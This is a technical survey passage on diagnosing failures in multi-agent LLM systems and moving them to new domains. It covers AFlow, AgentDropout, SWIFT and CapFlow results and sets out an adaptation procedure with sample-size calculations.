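The replacement should use only information that the agent had. Otherwise, a developer could insert the right answer at step 19 and conclude that step 19 was to blame. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores diagnoses by whether the proposed correction works on replay, though according to the paper, an effective correction need not be at the earliest cause. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) needs no handwritten correction because it resamples the suspected step from the same model and measures how the outcomes change.

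Restarting from the first step is a poorer test. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) notes that it is costly and that the new run may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. Replays also need a simulated environment if the agents can send emails or pay refunds.

A developer can also replace a whole agent with a stronger model or a person. If the stronger model solves the problem, the old one was probably too weak for the role. If the system still fails when the person supplies correct outputs, another part of the system has a fault.

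Removing an agent shows whether the system needs it. Magentic-One's score dropped sharply without its file-reading agent, which shows that the tasks required files, but not that the agent was free of errors. Removal is most informative for agents that add no tool, such as reviewers. If the score over many tasks stays the same without a reviewer, the developer can leave it out and make fewer model calls.

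| Symptom | Likely cause | First test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A wrong answer from correct sources | An agent misread or miscalculated something | Correct that step and replay the rest |
| An agent asks for or guesses a fact that another agent has | The handoff left it out | Add the fact to the agent's input and replay |
| The same action again and again | Lost history, or a tool error the agent can't see | Read the exact input to the second attempt |
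| The run ends with work unfinished | A stopping phrase or limit took effect too early | Check which rule ended the run |
| The run continues after a good answer | The stopping rule doesn't recognize success | Apply the rule to the message with the answer |
| No answer, or one the program can't read | A format error | Extract the answer by hand and score it again |
| The reviewer approves faulty work | The reviewer lacks a test or the original requirements | Give it work with known faults |
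| An agent announces an action but doesn't take it | A missing or malformed tool call | Compare the message with the tool log |
| The same input succeeds only sometimes | Random variation at an early step | Replay ten times from several checkpoints |
| Every agent does its part but the result is wrong | A bad division of the task, or a faulty final merge | Give the last step correct inputs |

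## Moving a working system to another domain

Each repair after a failed run fits a system more closely to the tasks it failed on. AutoGen's developers wrote facts about household objects for ALFWorld, and the Magentic-One team added login instructions for WebArena. After enough of these changes, knowledge of one domain is mixed in with parts that would work in any domain. Search programs tune systems in a similar way, but automatically. Researchers can then freeze the tuned system, run it on another domain's tasks and measure how much its performance drops.

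The fullest test of this kind used two search programs: AFlow, which adds steps to an almost empty workflow, and AgentDropout, which removes agents and links from a fully connected team.

### How AFlow builds a workflow

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) represents each workflow as a short Python program that calls a language model. The program can use ready-made operators, such as ones that review an answer, choose among several answers or test code. AFlow searches over programs and their prompts while keeping the model and its settings fixed.

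1. It sets aside 20% of the tasks for tuning, runs a blank workflow on them five times and keeps the tasks whose scores vary most.
2. It picks a parent from the three best workflows so far and the blank one.
3. A language model reads the parent, a record of which earlier changes helped, and logs that show each answer beside the expected one. It then makes one change.
4. The search runs the new workflow five times on the tuning tasks and records the average score.
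5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for up to 20 rounds, or until the best three workflows stop improving, and returns the best one.

In step 2, workflow *i* with score *s*ᵢ becomes the parent with probability

*P*ᵢ = 0.2/*n* + 0.8 · e^(0.4(*s*ᵢ − *s*_max)) / Σⱼ e^(0.4(*s*ⱼ − *s*_max)),

where *n* is the number of candidates and *s*_max the highest score. If two workflows score 90 and 88 points and the blank one 80, their chances are 61%, 31% and 8%. The search therefore mostly extends good designs but sometimes starts afresh.

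Across six benchmarks in question answering, programming and mathematics, GPT-4o mini averaged 72.8% with a single call, 76.0% with a vote over five answers and 80.3% with AFlow's workflows. The best workflows are tailored to their benchmarks. For competition mathematics, the workflow runs a Python program, writes three more solutions, chooses one and puts the final answer in the LaTeX box that the grader expects. For short programming tasks, it writes three programs, picks one, tests it and repairs it if a test fails.

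Tuning also fits a workflow to the model used during tuning. On the programming test HumanEval, GPT-4o mini scored 94.7% with a workflow that AFlow found using the same model and 90.8% with one found using DeepSeek-V2.5, a difference of about five problems.

### How AgentDropout removes agents and links

*AgentDropout* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the role prompts as given and tunes only which agents take part in each round and whose messages each agent reads.

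1. Every possible link gets a weight of 0.5.
2. The program samples 10 or 20 communication graphs, including each link with a probability equal to its weight, and runs them on training tasks.
3. It raises the weights of links that appear in high-scoring graphs.
4. In each round of the conversation, it removes the agents whose links have the lowest total weight.
5. It resets the weights, trains them again with a penalty for complicated graphs, and removes the weakest links.

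Step 3 uses a standard estimate from reinforcement learning. If graph *G*ₘ scores *μ*(*G*ₘ) and had probability *p*(*G*ₘ) of being sampled, the weights move in the direction

(1/*M*) Σₘ *μ*(*G*ₘ) ∇ log *p*(*G*ₘ),

where *M* is the number of sampled graphs. The method needs only about 40 training tasks. It removes 10% or 20% of the agents, along with all their links, and then 10% or 20% of the remaining links. With Llama 3 8B, it raised the average over six tests from 65.7% to 68.7% and cut input tokens by about 30%.

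Wang and colleagues also tuned the graph on each of four mathematics tests and used it on the other three. Across the twelve pairings, accuracy averaged 0.7 points lower than when the graph was tuned on the test's own tasks. They call this domain transferability, but all four tests are mathematics. They acknowledge that an unfamiliar domain would need new roles and prompts.

### Six domains

In *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, So, Jang and Kim (2026) moved systems much further. They tuned AFlow and AgentDropout on each of six domains and tested every result on all six, without further changes:

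- **Legal:** choosing the ruling for which a court cites an earlier case.
- **Detective:** finding the answers consistent with the facts of a crime.
- **Multi-hop:** combining facts from several documents.
- **Science:** university-level calculations.
- **Mathematics:** problems that require a theorem.
- **Common sense:** true-or-false questions that require several facts.

AFlow had up to 100 training examples per domain, and AgentDropout had 60. AgentDropout doesn't write roles, so another program, AgentInit, first created five roles for each domain. The researchers used two open models, GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and repeated every setting three times.

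The table shows AgentDropout's accuracy in percent with GPT-oss-20B. Bold figures are in-domain scores. The last column compares each team's scores on the other five domains' tests with those of the teams tuned for those domains.

| Tuned on | Legal | Detective | Multi-hop | Science | Mathematics | Common sense | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal | **63.5** | 44.2 | 57.4 | 41.8 | 65.5 | 70.0 | −0.5 |
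| Detective | 53.4 | **47.9** | 53.8 | 35.8 | 54.4 | 19.5 | −16.0 |
| Multi-hop | 63.2 | 49.0 | **58.4** | 40.1 | 65.4 | 73.8 | +1.0 |
| Science | 61.8 | 34.2 | 54.9 | **38.9** | 62.8 | 47.5 | −9.0 |
| Mathematics | 62.2 | 47.2 | 57.5 | 36.9 | **63.8** | 75.1 | −0.5 |
| Common sense | 0.6 | 0.5 | 41.5 | 0.1 | 15.7 | **72.5** | −42.8 |

The legal team's accuracy falls from 63.5% on its own test to an average of 55.78% on the other five domains' tests, which So and colleagues use to illustrate the loss from changing domains. Most of that drop reflects harder tests. The teams tuned for those five domains average only 56.3% on their own tests, so the legal team lost about half a point by working outside its domain. The mathematics team lost about as little, and the multi-hop team did slightly better than the teams tuned for each test.

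### The true-or-false team

Most of the serious losses involve the common-sense domain. Its team scored 72.5% on common-sense questions but 0.6% on legal questions, where guessing among the five options would score about 20%. Even a team that reasoned badly about law would sometimes pick the right option, so this one must have been giving answers that weren't among the options.

This happens because its role prompts require the last agent, the Answer Synthesizer, to return a strict True/False or yes/no. In one trace, the question asked which of several lettered actions could have prevented a crime. An earlier agent favoured options B and D, but the Answer Synthesizer replied "True".

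Format also lowers accuracy in the other direction. The detective team's last agent has to list option letters, and that team scored 19.5% on the true-or-false questions, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Moves into and out of the common-sense domain account for 86% of the accuracy lost in the table. The average loss over the other 20 moves is 2.4 points.

A strict answer format doesn't always lower scores this much. The legal team's last agent must return an option number, yet the team scored 65.5% on mathematics problems. Perhaps the model ignores that instruction when a problem has no options, whereas it can answer "True" to almost anything.

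### The same test with AFlow and Qwen3

AFlow's workflows lost less when moved to another domain, an average of 3.8 points with GPT-oss-20B. One reason is that tuning on a domain sometimes gave no advantage there. On science, the workflow tuned on science scored 33.0%, lower than all five workflows tuned on other domains.

Some of the prompts are plainly overfitted. One in the multi-hop workflow tells the model to replace any numeric answer with the name of the highest mountain in the text. This instruction must have corrected one or two training answers, but it evidently had little effect elsewhere, since the multi-hop workflows averaged 62.0% on mathematics.

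Results also depended on chance in the search. Three AFlow searches on mathematics with Qwen3 produced workflows that scored 63.4%, 27.0% and 62.2% in that same domain. A developer who ran only one search and got a poor workflow could easily mistake its low score in a new domain for a failure to transfer.

With Qwen3, the AgentDropout team tuned on true-or-false questions again transferred poorly, scoring 63.0% in its own domain and between 0.1% and 15.6% in the others. The team tuned on law did better, beating the team tuned for the test domain in four of the five other domains. It scored 47.8% on science, the best result of any AgentDropout team there. The paper's appendix suggests that the legal team transferred poorly, citing a fall from 69.7% on law to 30.6% on detective questions and 39.1% on science, but those figures belong to the AFlow workflow tuned on science.

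### Role prompts or links?

The term "topological overfitting" for the losses comes from So and colleagues, who count both the role prompts and the links between agents as topology. The term therefore doesn't indicate which of the two fails to transfer. To test this, they swapped the prompts and the links one at a time in AgentDropout's teams.

| Test | Own roles and links | Links from other domains | Role prompts from other domains |
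| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal | 63.5% | −0.6 | −15.2 |
| Detective | 47.9% | +2.8 | −13.4 |
| Multi-hop | 58.4% | −5.4 | −10.0 |
| Science | 38.9% | −0.2 | −8.6 |
| Mathematics | 63.8% | −2.5 | −12.2 |
| Common sense | 72.5% | −1.5 | −18.6 |

Role prompts from other domains lowered scores by 13.0 points on average, while links from other domains lowered them by only 1.2. If topology means only who can send messages to whom, there was hardly any topological overfitting, so "role-prompt overfitting" would be a better name.

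Even that overstates how specialised the roles are, because the role prompts include the answer format. With role prompts from other domains, accuracy on the legal test was 48.3%. The five complete teams transferred from other domains averaged 48.2%, or 60.2% without the true-or-false team. If swapping the prompts had the same effect as transferring whole teams, a single format instruction caused most of the 15-point drop. The effect of telling a model to act as a legal expert or a calculator remains unknown without a test that uses another domain's roles but replaces the format instruction.

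The method may also partly explain why links have such a small effect. In its original settings, AgentDropout removes only a small share of the agents and then of the remaining links, so the graphs for two domains may still share many links. A method that builds sparser graphs might show larger losses. Links matter more only in the multi-hop test, probably because its team has to pass the evidence for one fact to the agent that looks for the next.

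### "Illusory coordination"

Teams that kept their accuracy in a new domain often did not work as designed. In one trace, the legal team received a question about a heat engine's efficiency, and its Legal Text Extractor tried to solve the physics problem. In another, the Validator ignored the answer it was supposed to check and solved the problem again. So and colleagues call this combination of high accuracy and poor teamwork illusory coordination.

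In one study, a language model assigned failure types from the MAST taxonomy to 100 traces from agent teams in new domains. About 59% of the failures fell into six types related to agents' roles and the links between agents. The study gives no such count for teams in their original domains, so the figure doesn't show that changing domains caused these failures.

They also propose two measures of teamwork. Both use a small model that turns texts into vectors, so a program can calculate how similar two texts are.

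**Role alignment** is high if an agent's output resembles its role prompt and differs from the other agents' outputs:

*R* = *S*₁ × (1 − *S*₂)

*S*₁ is the output's similarity to the role prompt, and *S*₂ is its average similarity to the other agents' outputs. With *S*₁ = 0.4 and *S*₂ = 0.7, role alignment is 0.12.

**Connection significance** is meant to show whether an agent uses the messages it receives. Each message gets a weight *α*, which is larger the more the agent's output resembles the message. The weights of the messages, the question and the role prompt add up to 1. A language model then decides whether each message could help the agent (*s* = +1) or not (*s* = −1), and the score is

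*O* = Σ *αs*.

Text similarity is a poor measure of whether an agent has done its job. A calculator agent that returns "42" has done what it was asked, but its answer doesn't resemble its instructions. An agent that repeated its instructions without calculating anything would score higher. When all the agents correctly agree, *S*₂ rises and role alignment falls. The measure also depends heavily on the type of question. The multi-hop team's role alignment on its own questions was only 38% of its value on detective questions.

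Connection significance changes little when an agent ignores a message. Suppose an agent's output has similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to two helpful messages, 0.2 to its role prompt and 0.5 to the question, which gives a score of 0.59. If the output had nothing in common with either message, the score would still be 0.41, because the formula gives even unrelated texts a sizeable weight. The score therefore depends mainly on the verdicts of the language model, which is prompted to judge only whether a message could be helpful. Removing or replacing a message and running the agent again would be a more direct test.

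On individual tests, both measures correlate only weakly with accuracy, with coefficients from about −0.10 to 0.12. So and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor indicator of teamwork. But the correlations would also be weak if the measures captured teamwork poorly, or if teamwork contributed little to accuracy. The traces are better evidence that agents abandoned their roles, though a few selected examples can't show how often this happened.

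### No single-agent baseline

So and colleagues attribute the cases of high accuracy to the strength of the underlying model, which can solve many of the problems alone. Testing this would require a single agent's score on the same questions, but they don't report one in the main text or the appendix, although *MASLab*, the codebase they used, is designed to run many methods under the same conditions.

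Without a single-model baseline, we cannot tell how much of a team's ability transferred. If GPT-oss-20B alone scores 65% on the mathematics test, the legal team's 65.5% reflects the model's own ability, and the team added almost nothing. If the model alone scores 50%, most of the benefit of using a team transferred.

AFlow's legal workflow is the closest to a baseline. Its only printed prompt is "Solve it.", which is the prompt the search started with, but the workflow may call the model more than once.

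| Test | AFlow's "Solve it." workflow | AgentDropout team tuned for the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal | 61.7% | 63.5% |
| Detective | 41.2% | 47.9% |
| Multi-hop | 47.6% | 58.4% |
| Science | 40.8% | 38.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.4% | 63.8% |
| Common sense | 68.9% | 72.5% |

The tuned teams of five did clearly better on detective and multi-hop questions but scored lower on science and mathematics. "Solve it." also averaged 54.4% over the six domains, compared with 52.9% for the AFlow workflows tuned for each domain. Tuning apparently helped little in several of these domains, so there was little benefit to lose in a transfer.

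### Other evidence on transfer

The share of a system's gain that remains in a new domain is a more useful measure, and it can be calculated from studies that do report a single-model score. In *Learning to Compose for Cross-domain Agentic Workflow Generation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write a workflow for each question. GPT-4o mini, which ran the workflows, averaged 77.6% alone on six tests in reasoning, programming and mathematics. The workflows raised this to 84.9% when the small model's training included every test's dataset, and to 82.6% when it excluded the dataset being tested. About two thirds of the gain remained, but the share ranged from 91% on short programming tasks to a third on competition mathematics. According to the paper's text, training excluded one dataset at a time, but its table suggests that a whole domain was excluded, which would be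 a harder test.

*Difficulty-Aware Agentic Orchestration for Query-Specific Multi-Agent Workflows* (Su, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller losses. Its system, DAAO, estimates a question's difficulty, then chooses the number of steps, the operators and each operator's model.

| Tuned on | Tested on | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics | Competition mathematics | 55.37% |
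| Programming | Competition mathematics | 54.46% |
| Grade-school mathematics | Grade-school mathematics | 94.40% |
| Competition mathematics | Grade-school mathematics | 95.44% |

Su and colleagues take the score in the second row as a sign of overfitting to programming. But the loss is only 0.9 points, or four to five problems, and the system tuned on programming still beat all the competing systems, the best of which scored 52.42%. DAAO probably transfers well because tuning changes which ready-made operators it chooses, which leaves little room for writing a domain's answer format into a prompt.

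*AutoRefine* (2026) extracts reusable instructions and code from an agent's earlier runs, whether or not the agent works in a team. On office and professional tasks, material from the same domain raised the pass rate by 14.2 points on average, and material from other domains raised it by 7.0. The test favours transfer, because related tasks keep the same sequence of steps and change only the subject matter. Moving between benchmarks within one subject had a smaller effect in *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026), where prompts and model choices tuned on one mathematics benchmark changed accuracy on another by −1.2 points in one direction and +0.2 in the other.

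Among hand-designed systems, MetaGPT's team of software roles never reached the mathematics when given an algebra problem, but this was a single run. Magentic-One's agents transferred between three tests, though all three tests relied on the web.

### Tools, checkers and task structure

The experiments by So and colleagues with AFlow and AgentDropout in six domains mainly test role prompts and answer formats. They didn't include agents that use tools or browse the web, so a real system could lose more performance when it moves to a new domain than their results suggest.

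A search can add a domain's tools to a workflow, but only if those tools already exist. *FlowScout* (2026) describes a program that adds or revises a tool call when an agent uses the wrong tool, and rewrites the prompt that produces a tool's inputs when those inputs are invalid. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports tuning AFlow for a specialist domain for about $44, which produced a workflow that included a step to verify the essential tools.

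A tool can also remain available in the new domain but no longer be useful. AFlow's mathematics workflow begins by writing and running a Python program. Given a question about a court ruling, it would try up to three times to write a program that runs. If all three attempts failed, it would pass the word "error" to the next step as the program's output. Three of its four candidate answers don't use that output, so the workflow might still succeed, but the calls made to write the program would be wasted.

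Wang, Xu and colleagues compared the most successful workflows in their collection. Analysing a question from several angles and combining several answers appeared in more than one domain, while testing code was specific to programming. AFlow's programming workflow relies on running a program against test cases to decide whether to repair it. A legal answer comes with no test cases. A developer could keep the same graph and replace the test with a reviewer agent, but a reviewer's approval is weaker evidence than a passed test.

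A system moved to a new domain may need different links between its agents, even if its prompts, tools and checks suit the new tasks. *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization Across Node, Edge, and Graph* (2026) tuned teams with four different topologies separately on each of four benchmarks, keeping the links between agents fixed. After tuning, the centralized team was best at financial analysis, the decentralized team at web research and office tasks, and the hybrid team at crafting in Minecraft. Kim and colleagues did not tune their teams this way, but their best topology on each benchmark matched these results. A developer who moves a centralized team from financial analysis to office tasks could therefore rewrite every prompt well and still have a poor arrangement of agents.

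## Rebuilding a system for a new domain

A developer whose system loses accuracy in a new domain can repeat the search there, but each search costs money and needs a set of scored tasks. Several methods from 2026 instead use the results of earlier searches to write a workflow for the new task directly. This makes the design step very cheap, but most of the methods' tests use tasks similar to those in the earlier searches. Developers can also adapt a hand-built system part by part.

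### Writing a workflow in one pass

*Why Search When You Can Transfer?* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SWIFT, which writes a workflow for an unseen task with a single model call. The team, different from the Du and colleagues who introduced debate, noticed that searches for workflows kept producing similar designs, with voting among several solutions in mathematics and a loop of testing and repair in programming.

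SWIFT works from the records of earlier AFlow searches on other tasks:

1. For each earlier task, the program takes the best workflow, one that scored less than 60% of the best, and one that scored zero, along with the error logs of the two failures.
2. A language model compares them and writes design rules, which describe the operators and arrangements that worked, and output contracts. An output contract states the exact format a step must produce so that the next step, or the grader, can read it.
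3. For the new task, the program builds a prompt from a short task description, six available operators, the rules, the contracts and the best workflows from other tasks as examples.
4. A model writes the whole workflow as a Python program, which then runs on the test questions without further tuning.

The contracts address a common failure, in which a workflow finds the right number but returns "The answer is 42" to a grader that accepts only "42". In SWIFT's workflow for grade-school mathematics, three calls solve the problem, a fourth picks the most consistent solution, and a fifth extracts the number without units or explanation. For competition mathematics, the last call puts the answer in a LaTeX box. The true-or-false team in the previous section failed because it kept its old answer format in every new domain, whereas SWIFT writes a new format for each task.

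### SWIFT's results

All scores are percentages obtained with GPT-4o mini. SWIFT had no access to the search records or workflows of the task it was tested on.

| Test | Model alone | AFlow | SWIFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grade-school mathematics | 87.45 | 91.16 | 94.31 |
| Competition mathematics | 46.29 | 51.28 | 55.14 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 87.08 | 90.93 | 95.42 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 71.83 | 81.67 | 83.28 |
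| MultiArith (arithmetic word problems) | 96.85 | 96.22 | 98.54 |
| Average | 77.90 | 82.25 | 85.34 |

SWIFT's three-point lead over AFlow is less certain than it appears in the table, because Du and colleagues took the baseline scores from another paper. Wang and colleagues also ran AFlow with GPT-4o mini, in the cross-domain study described in the previous section, and got higher scores. Their AFlow workflows averaged 82.05% on the first four tests, compared with 82.04% for SWIFT. The two studies' settings differ, since the model alone also scored about 2.5 points higher in Wang and colleagues' study, but SWIFT's advantage in accuracy still needs a direct test.

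SWIFT's advantage in time and cost is much clearer. It produced its workflow for competition mathematics in eight seconds for $0.004, while AFlow took 184 minutes and $22.50. Running either workflow on the test cost about $1.70. SWIFT needs records of earlier searches, and a developer who also had to pay for those would break even after about five new tasks.

Much of the transfer is also from one mathematics test to another. Du and colleagues call MultiArith the purest test of transfer because the examples included no MultiArith workflow, but the examples did include grade-school mathematics. The model alone also solved nearly 97% of the MultiArith problems, so SWIFT's gain amounts to about eight problems out of 480.

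Four more tests compare SWIFT only with the model alone:

| Test | Questions | Model alone | SWIFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 800 | 81.0% | 95.8% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice mathematics) | 204 | 52.9% | 79.9% |
| AIME 2024–25 (competition mathematics) | 48 | 8.3% | 14.6% |
| BigCodeBench (programs that use libraries) | 912 | 31.6% | 34.3% |

The AQuA result is impressive because none of the examples had multiple-choice answers. But SWIFT's workflow made five calls per question, and a majority vote over five calls might have produced part of the gain.

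BigCodeBench had the smallest gain. Du and colleagues attribute 71% of the failures there to Python modules missing from the test environment, a problem that a workflow can't fix. They suggest that the code itself was about as good as on MBPP, but that is too generous, because a program that stopped at a missing module might have contained other errors.

Transferred instructions can also lead to wrong answers. In one AQuA puzzle, an orange costs 18, a pineapple costs 27 and grapes cost 15, and the task is to find the price of a mango. Each price is three times the number of letters in the name ("grape" for grapes), so the answer is 15. The workflow followed its mathematics examples, looked for a relationship between the numbers, and answered 20.

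Stronger models leave less room for such gains. SWIFT raised GPT-4o mini from four to seven correct answers on 48 AIME problems. *DynaFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B, a 2026 model, solved 83 of 90 AIME problems by reasoning step by step.

### Which components carried over

Du and colleagues removed or changed one component at a time. The last column shows how much of SWIFT's gain over the model alone remained after each change. The model alone averaged 73.2% on these four tests.

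| Version | Average of four tests | Competition mathematics | Share of gain kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full SWIFT | 82.0% | 55.1% | 100% |
| Without design rules | 78.3% | 49.6% | 58% |
| Without output contracts | 77.9% | 50.4% | 54% |
| Random names for the operators | 77.1% | 49.6% | 44% |
| Examples from the wrong kind of task | 73.6% | 47.7% | 5% |
| Without examples | 62.7% | 2.5% | None |

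SWIFT kept 94% of its average score when random strings replaced the operator names. Du and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly transfer the arrangement of the steps, not the meaning of their names. But the model alone reaches 89% of SWIFT's score without any workflow, so the random names removed more than half of the workflow's benefit. The readable instructions inside the example workflows presumably stayed in place, so the test doesn't separate the arrangement of steps from everything else the examples contain.

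The result with examples from the wrong domain matters more to a developer changing domains. Using programming examples for mathematics tasks, or the reverse, produced almost no gain, even though the prompt still contained the rules and contracts. Without any examples, the score on competition mathematics fell far below the 46% the model scored on its own, so the workflow must have been broken or its answers unreadable.

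Removing the contracts lowered the score on each test by 2.6 to 4.7 points. Du and colleagues also report that contracts simplify workflows, from five steps to two for grade-school mathematics and from six to two for HumanEval. But the workflows labelled as SWIFT's in their appendix have five and six steps, the same numbers they report for workflows without contracts, so the claim about simpler workflows needs checking.

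### Storing reusable parts in a model's weights

SWIFT keeps its knowledge of earlier workflows in a prompt. CapFlow, the small model that Wang and colleagues trained, keeps it in the weights. The training data consist of more than 180 workflows for reasoning, programming and mathematics, with records of which questions each one solved. The method has three parts:

- **Decompose.** The original weights of Llama 3.2 3B stay fixed, and training produces eight small sets of changes to them, called capability bases.
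- **Recompose.** For each question, a small network gives every basis a weight, keeps the three largest and rescales them to add up to 1. Weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, for example, become 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The model then writes a workflow in one pass.
- **Decide.** During training, the program removes one basis at a time and measures how much less likely the model becomes to write a given workflow. If that workflow solved its question, the network learns to favour the bases that made it more likely. If it failed, the network learns to avoid them.

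If *M* is one of the model's original weight matrices and Δ*B*ₖ the change from basis *k*, the matrix for question *q* is

*M*(*q*) = *M* + Σₖ *α*ₖ(*q*) Δ*B*ₖ,

where *α*ₖ(*q*) is the rescaled weight. A basis doesn't necessarily correspond to a skill that a person would recognise, such as checking an answer.

Wang and colleagues then tested CapFlow on science questions, a domain it had not been trained on. AFlow searched for 20 rounds on each science test, and GPT-4o mini ran all the workflows.

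| Method | SciBench | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 28.40% | 34.16% |
| AFlow, 20 rounds | 41.40% | 42.18% |
| CapFlow, one pass | 41.60% | 42.41% |

CapFlow averaged 42.0% on science without a search in that domain, which is a good result even though its lead over AFlow's 41.8% is too small to be a real difference. That score depends on the exact settings, which were eight bases with three active. CapFlow averaged 38.2% with four bases and 37.7% with sixteen, and every other version in the paper also scored below AFlow. If the researchers chose the settings after seeing the science scores, the result overstates how well CapFlow would do in another new domain.

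According to the abstract, CapFlow does better in every setting than methods that use 20 rounds of search. But when training left out the dataset being tested, CapFlow averaged 72.43% over all eight tests, below AFlow's 72.93%.

### A new system for every question

Other recent systems adapt the workflow to each question. DynaFlow, from October 2026, trains a main agent that can answer directly, call a tool, or write a JavaScript program that runs other agents. The main agent reads the results and can then write another program. Li and colleagues trained it on 2,257 examples from a stronger model, then on 712 that a judge had screened for three faults:

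- The main agent presents an unproven claim as a fact.
- It steers a checking agent towards an expected answer.
- It fails to pass on information that a later agent needs.

A developer could check hand-written prompts for the same faults.

DynaFlow scored 88.1% on 688 questions, 10.9 points more than Self-Refine, a single agent that criticises and revises its own answers. Nearly all of that lead comes from HotpotQA, where DynaFlow's agents could search the web and Self-Refine couldn't. On the other 488 questions, DynaFlow scored 90.0% and Self-Refine 89.1%, a difference of four questions.

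In the same study, Li and colleagues tested transfer by running the workflow that AFlow had found for an older mathematics test, unchanged, on the 90 AIME problems. It solved 87, while DynaFlow solved all 90. An old workflow can work well on a similar test with a strong model, though the model solved most of these problems without any workflow.

A single reusable workflow may be enough for most questions within one domain. In *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026; not the CapFlow team) compared AFlow's best single workflow with ScoreFlow, which writes a new workflow for each question. The single workflow scored slightly higher on HumanEval and at most 1.5 points lower on the three other tests.

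Some newer generators need resources that a new domain may lack. *OOPMAS* (2026) creates agents and workflows for each question, then repairs the low-scoring ones over several rounds, so it needs a way to score each attempt. *WorkflowOps* (2026) reuses the order in which agents handed work to one another in past workflows and gains most on structured tasks where those patterns still apply. Li and colleagues report no test of GraphFlow on a domain left out of its training. *AgentCo-op* (2026) is meant for tasks without a benchmark. It assembles existing tools and agents and specifies the type of output each one passes on, much like an output contract.

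### A procedure for adapting a system

A hypothetical system reviews supplier contracts. A reader agent lists the clauses, a reviewer agent compares each one with company policy, and a program checks the result. If a check fails, the reviewer retries up to twice. A lawyer reads the final list. A hospital wants to use the system on discharge notes to list each patient's drugs and report whether the doctors started, stopped, changed or continued each one.

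1. **Measure a single agent first.** Give one agent the notes, the required format, and the team's tools and token budget, as in the earlier decision procedure.

2. **Keep the control flow at first.** The order of reading, reviewing, checking and human approval still makes sense, and leaving it alone makes the effect of other changes easier to see. What each step receives may have to change. The reviewer can judge most contract clauses separately, but a note might list a drug on admission, record that a doctor stopped it on the third day and restart it at discharge. The reader therefore has to collect all the mentions of a drug before the reviewer sees them.

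3. **Replace the role prompts and tools.** The reviewer no longer needs company policy, but it does need a dictionary that matches brand names to generic ones. Delete instructions that fixed particular problems with contracts, such as "ignore the definitions section". Replace the worked examples too, since SWIFT lost nearly all its gain with examples from the wrong kind of task.

4. **Restate the output contracts.** Put the new format in the prompt of the agent that writes the output and in the code that reads it.

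| Field | Contract review | Discharge notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Item | Clause number | Generic drug name |
| Evidence | Exact quotation | Exact quotation |
| Verdict | "acceptable" or "problem" | "started", "stopped", "changed", "continued" or "unclear" |

The program should reject any other verdict. A leftover "acceptable" then causes a visible error, whereas an unknown category in the support-desk file went unnoticed to a default branch. The agent can answer "unclear" instead of guessing.

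5. **Rebuild the checker.** A program can still confirm that each quotation appears in the document. That catches invented text, but "stopped warfarin last year" would pass as evidence that the patient still takes warfarin. The hospital needs a check of the verdict as well, such as a comparison with pharmacy records. Yue and colleagues found that checks pay off most when they are cheap and closely related to the quality of the result. To test the checker, give it correct lists and lists with planted errors, then count the false alarms and the errors it misses.

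6. **Compare again.** Run the single agent and the adapted team on notes that nobody used while writing the prompts. If the team does worse than expected, read the traces before rewriting anything. Yue and colleagues advise changing the graph if the wrong step ran or a necessary step was missing, because a better prompt is unlikely to fix that. This is also the time to try different links between the agents.

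A clinician replaces the lawyer at the end. If patient records must stay on the hospital's own computers, the hospital may also have to change the model and then run another comparison. SWIFT's workflows raised the scores of Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-8B on all six tests, but Gemma 3 12B fell from 58% to 48% on competition mathematics. Du and colleagues suspect that Gemma couldn't follow so many instructions in sequence.

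### How many test cases the comparison needs

Suppose the single agent handles 60% of the notes correctly and the hospital wants to detect an improvement to 65%. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. If each system gets its own random sample of notes, the number of notes per system is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

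where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies and 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. Here this gives

7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,470,

or about 1,500 notes for each system and 3,000 in all. With 100 notes per system, the hospital could reliably detect only a difference of about 18 points. A hundred cases are enough to notice a large gain or loss, but not to choose between two similar designs.

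Testing both systems on the same notes usually takes fewer. Some notes are easy and others hard, and with separate samples one system may happen to get more of the easy ones. With shared notes, that source of error disappears. Notes that both systems get right or both get wrong don't favour either one, so the comparison depends on the notes where only one system is right. If *d* is the share of such notes and *δ* the difference in accuracy, the approximate number of shared notes is

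*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − *δ*²) / *δ*².

| Notes on which only one system is right | Shared notes needed to detect 5 points |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 310 |
| 15% | 460 |
| 30% | 930 |
| 47% | 1,470 |

The last row applies if the two systems' errors are unrelated. Each system then must process as many notes as before, but the hospital still needs to label only half as many. Two versions of a system that run on the same model will often fail on the same notes, which puts them nearer the top of the table. The hospital can label 100 notes, run both systems on them to estimate *d*, and then calculate how many more it needs to label.

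These figures count each note as a single case, correct only if the whole list is right. Counting each drug separately gives a larger sample but adds less information than its size suggests, because errors within a note tend to occur together. Suppose 150 notes list ten drugs each and the correlation between errors in the same note is 0.2. By the formula used earlier for similar answers in a debate, each note is equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 3.6 independent cases, so the 1,500 drugs are equivalent to about 540.
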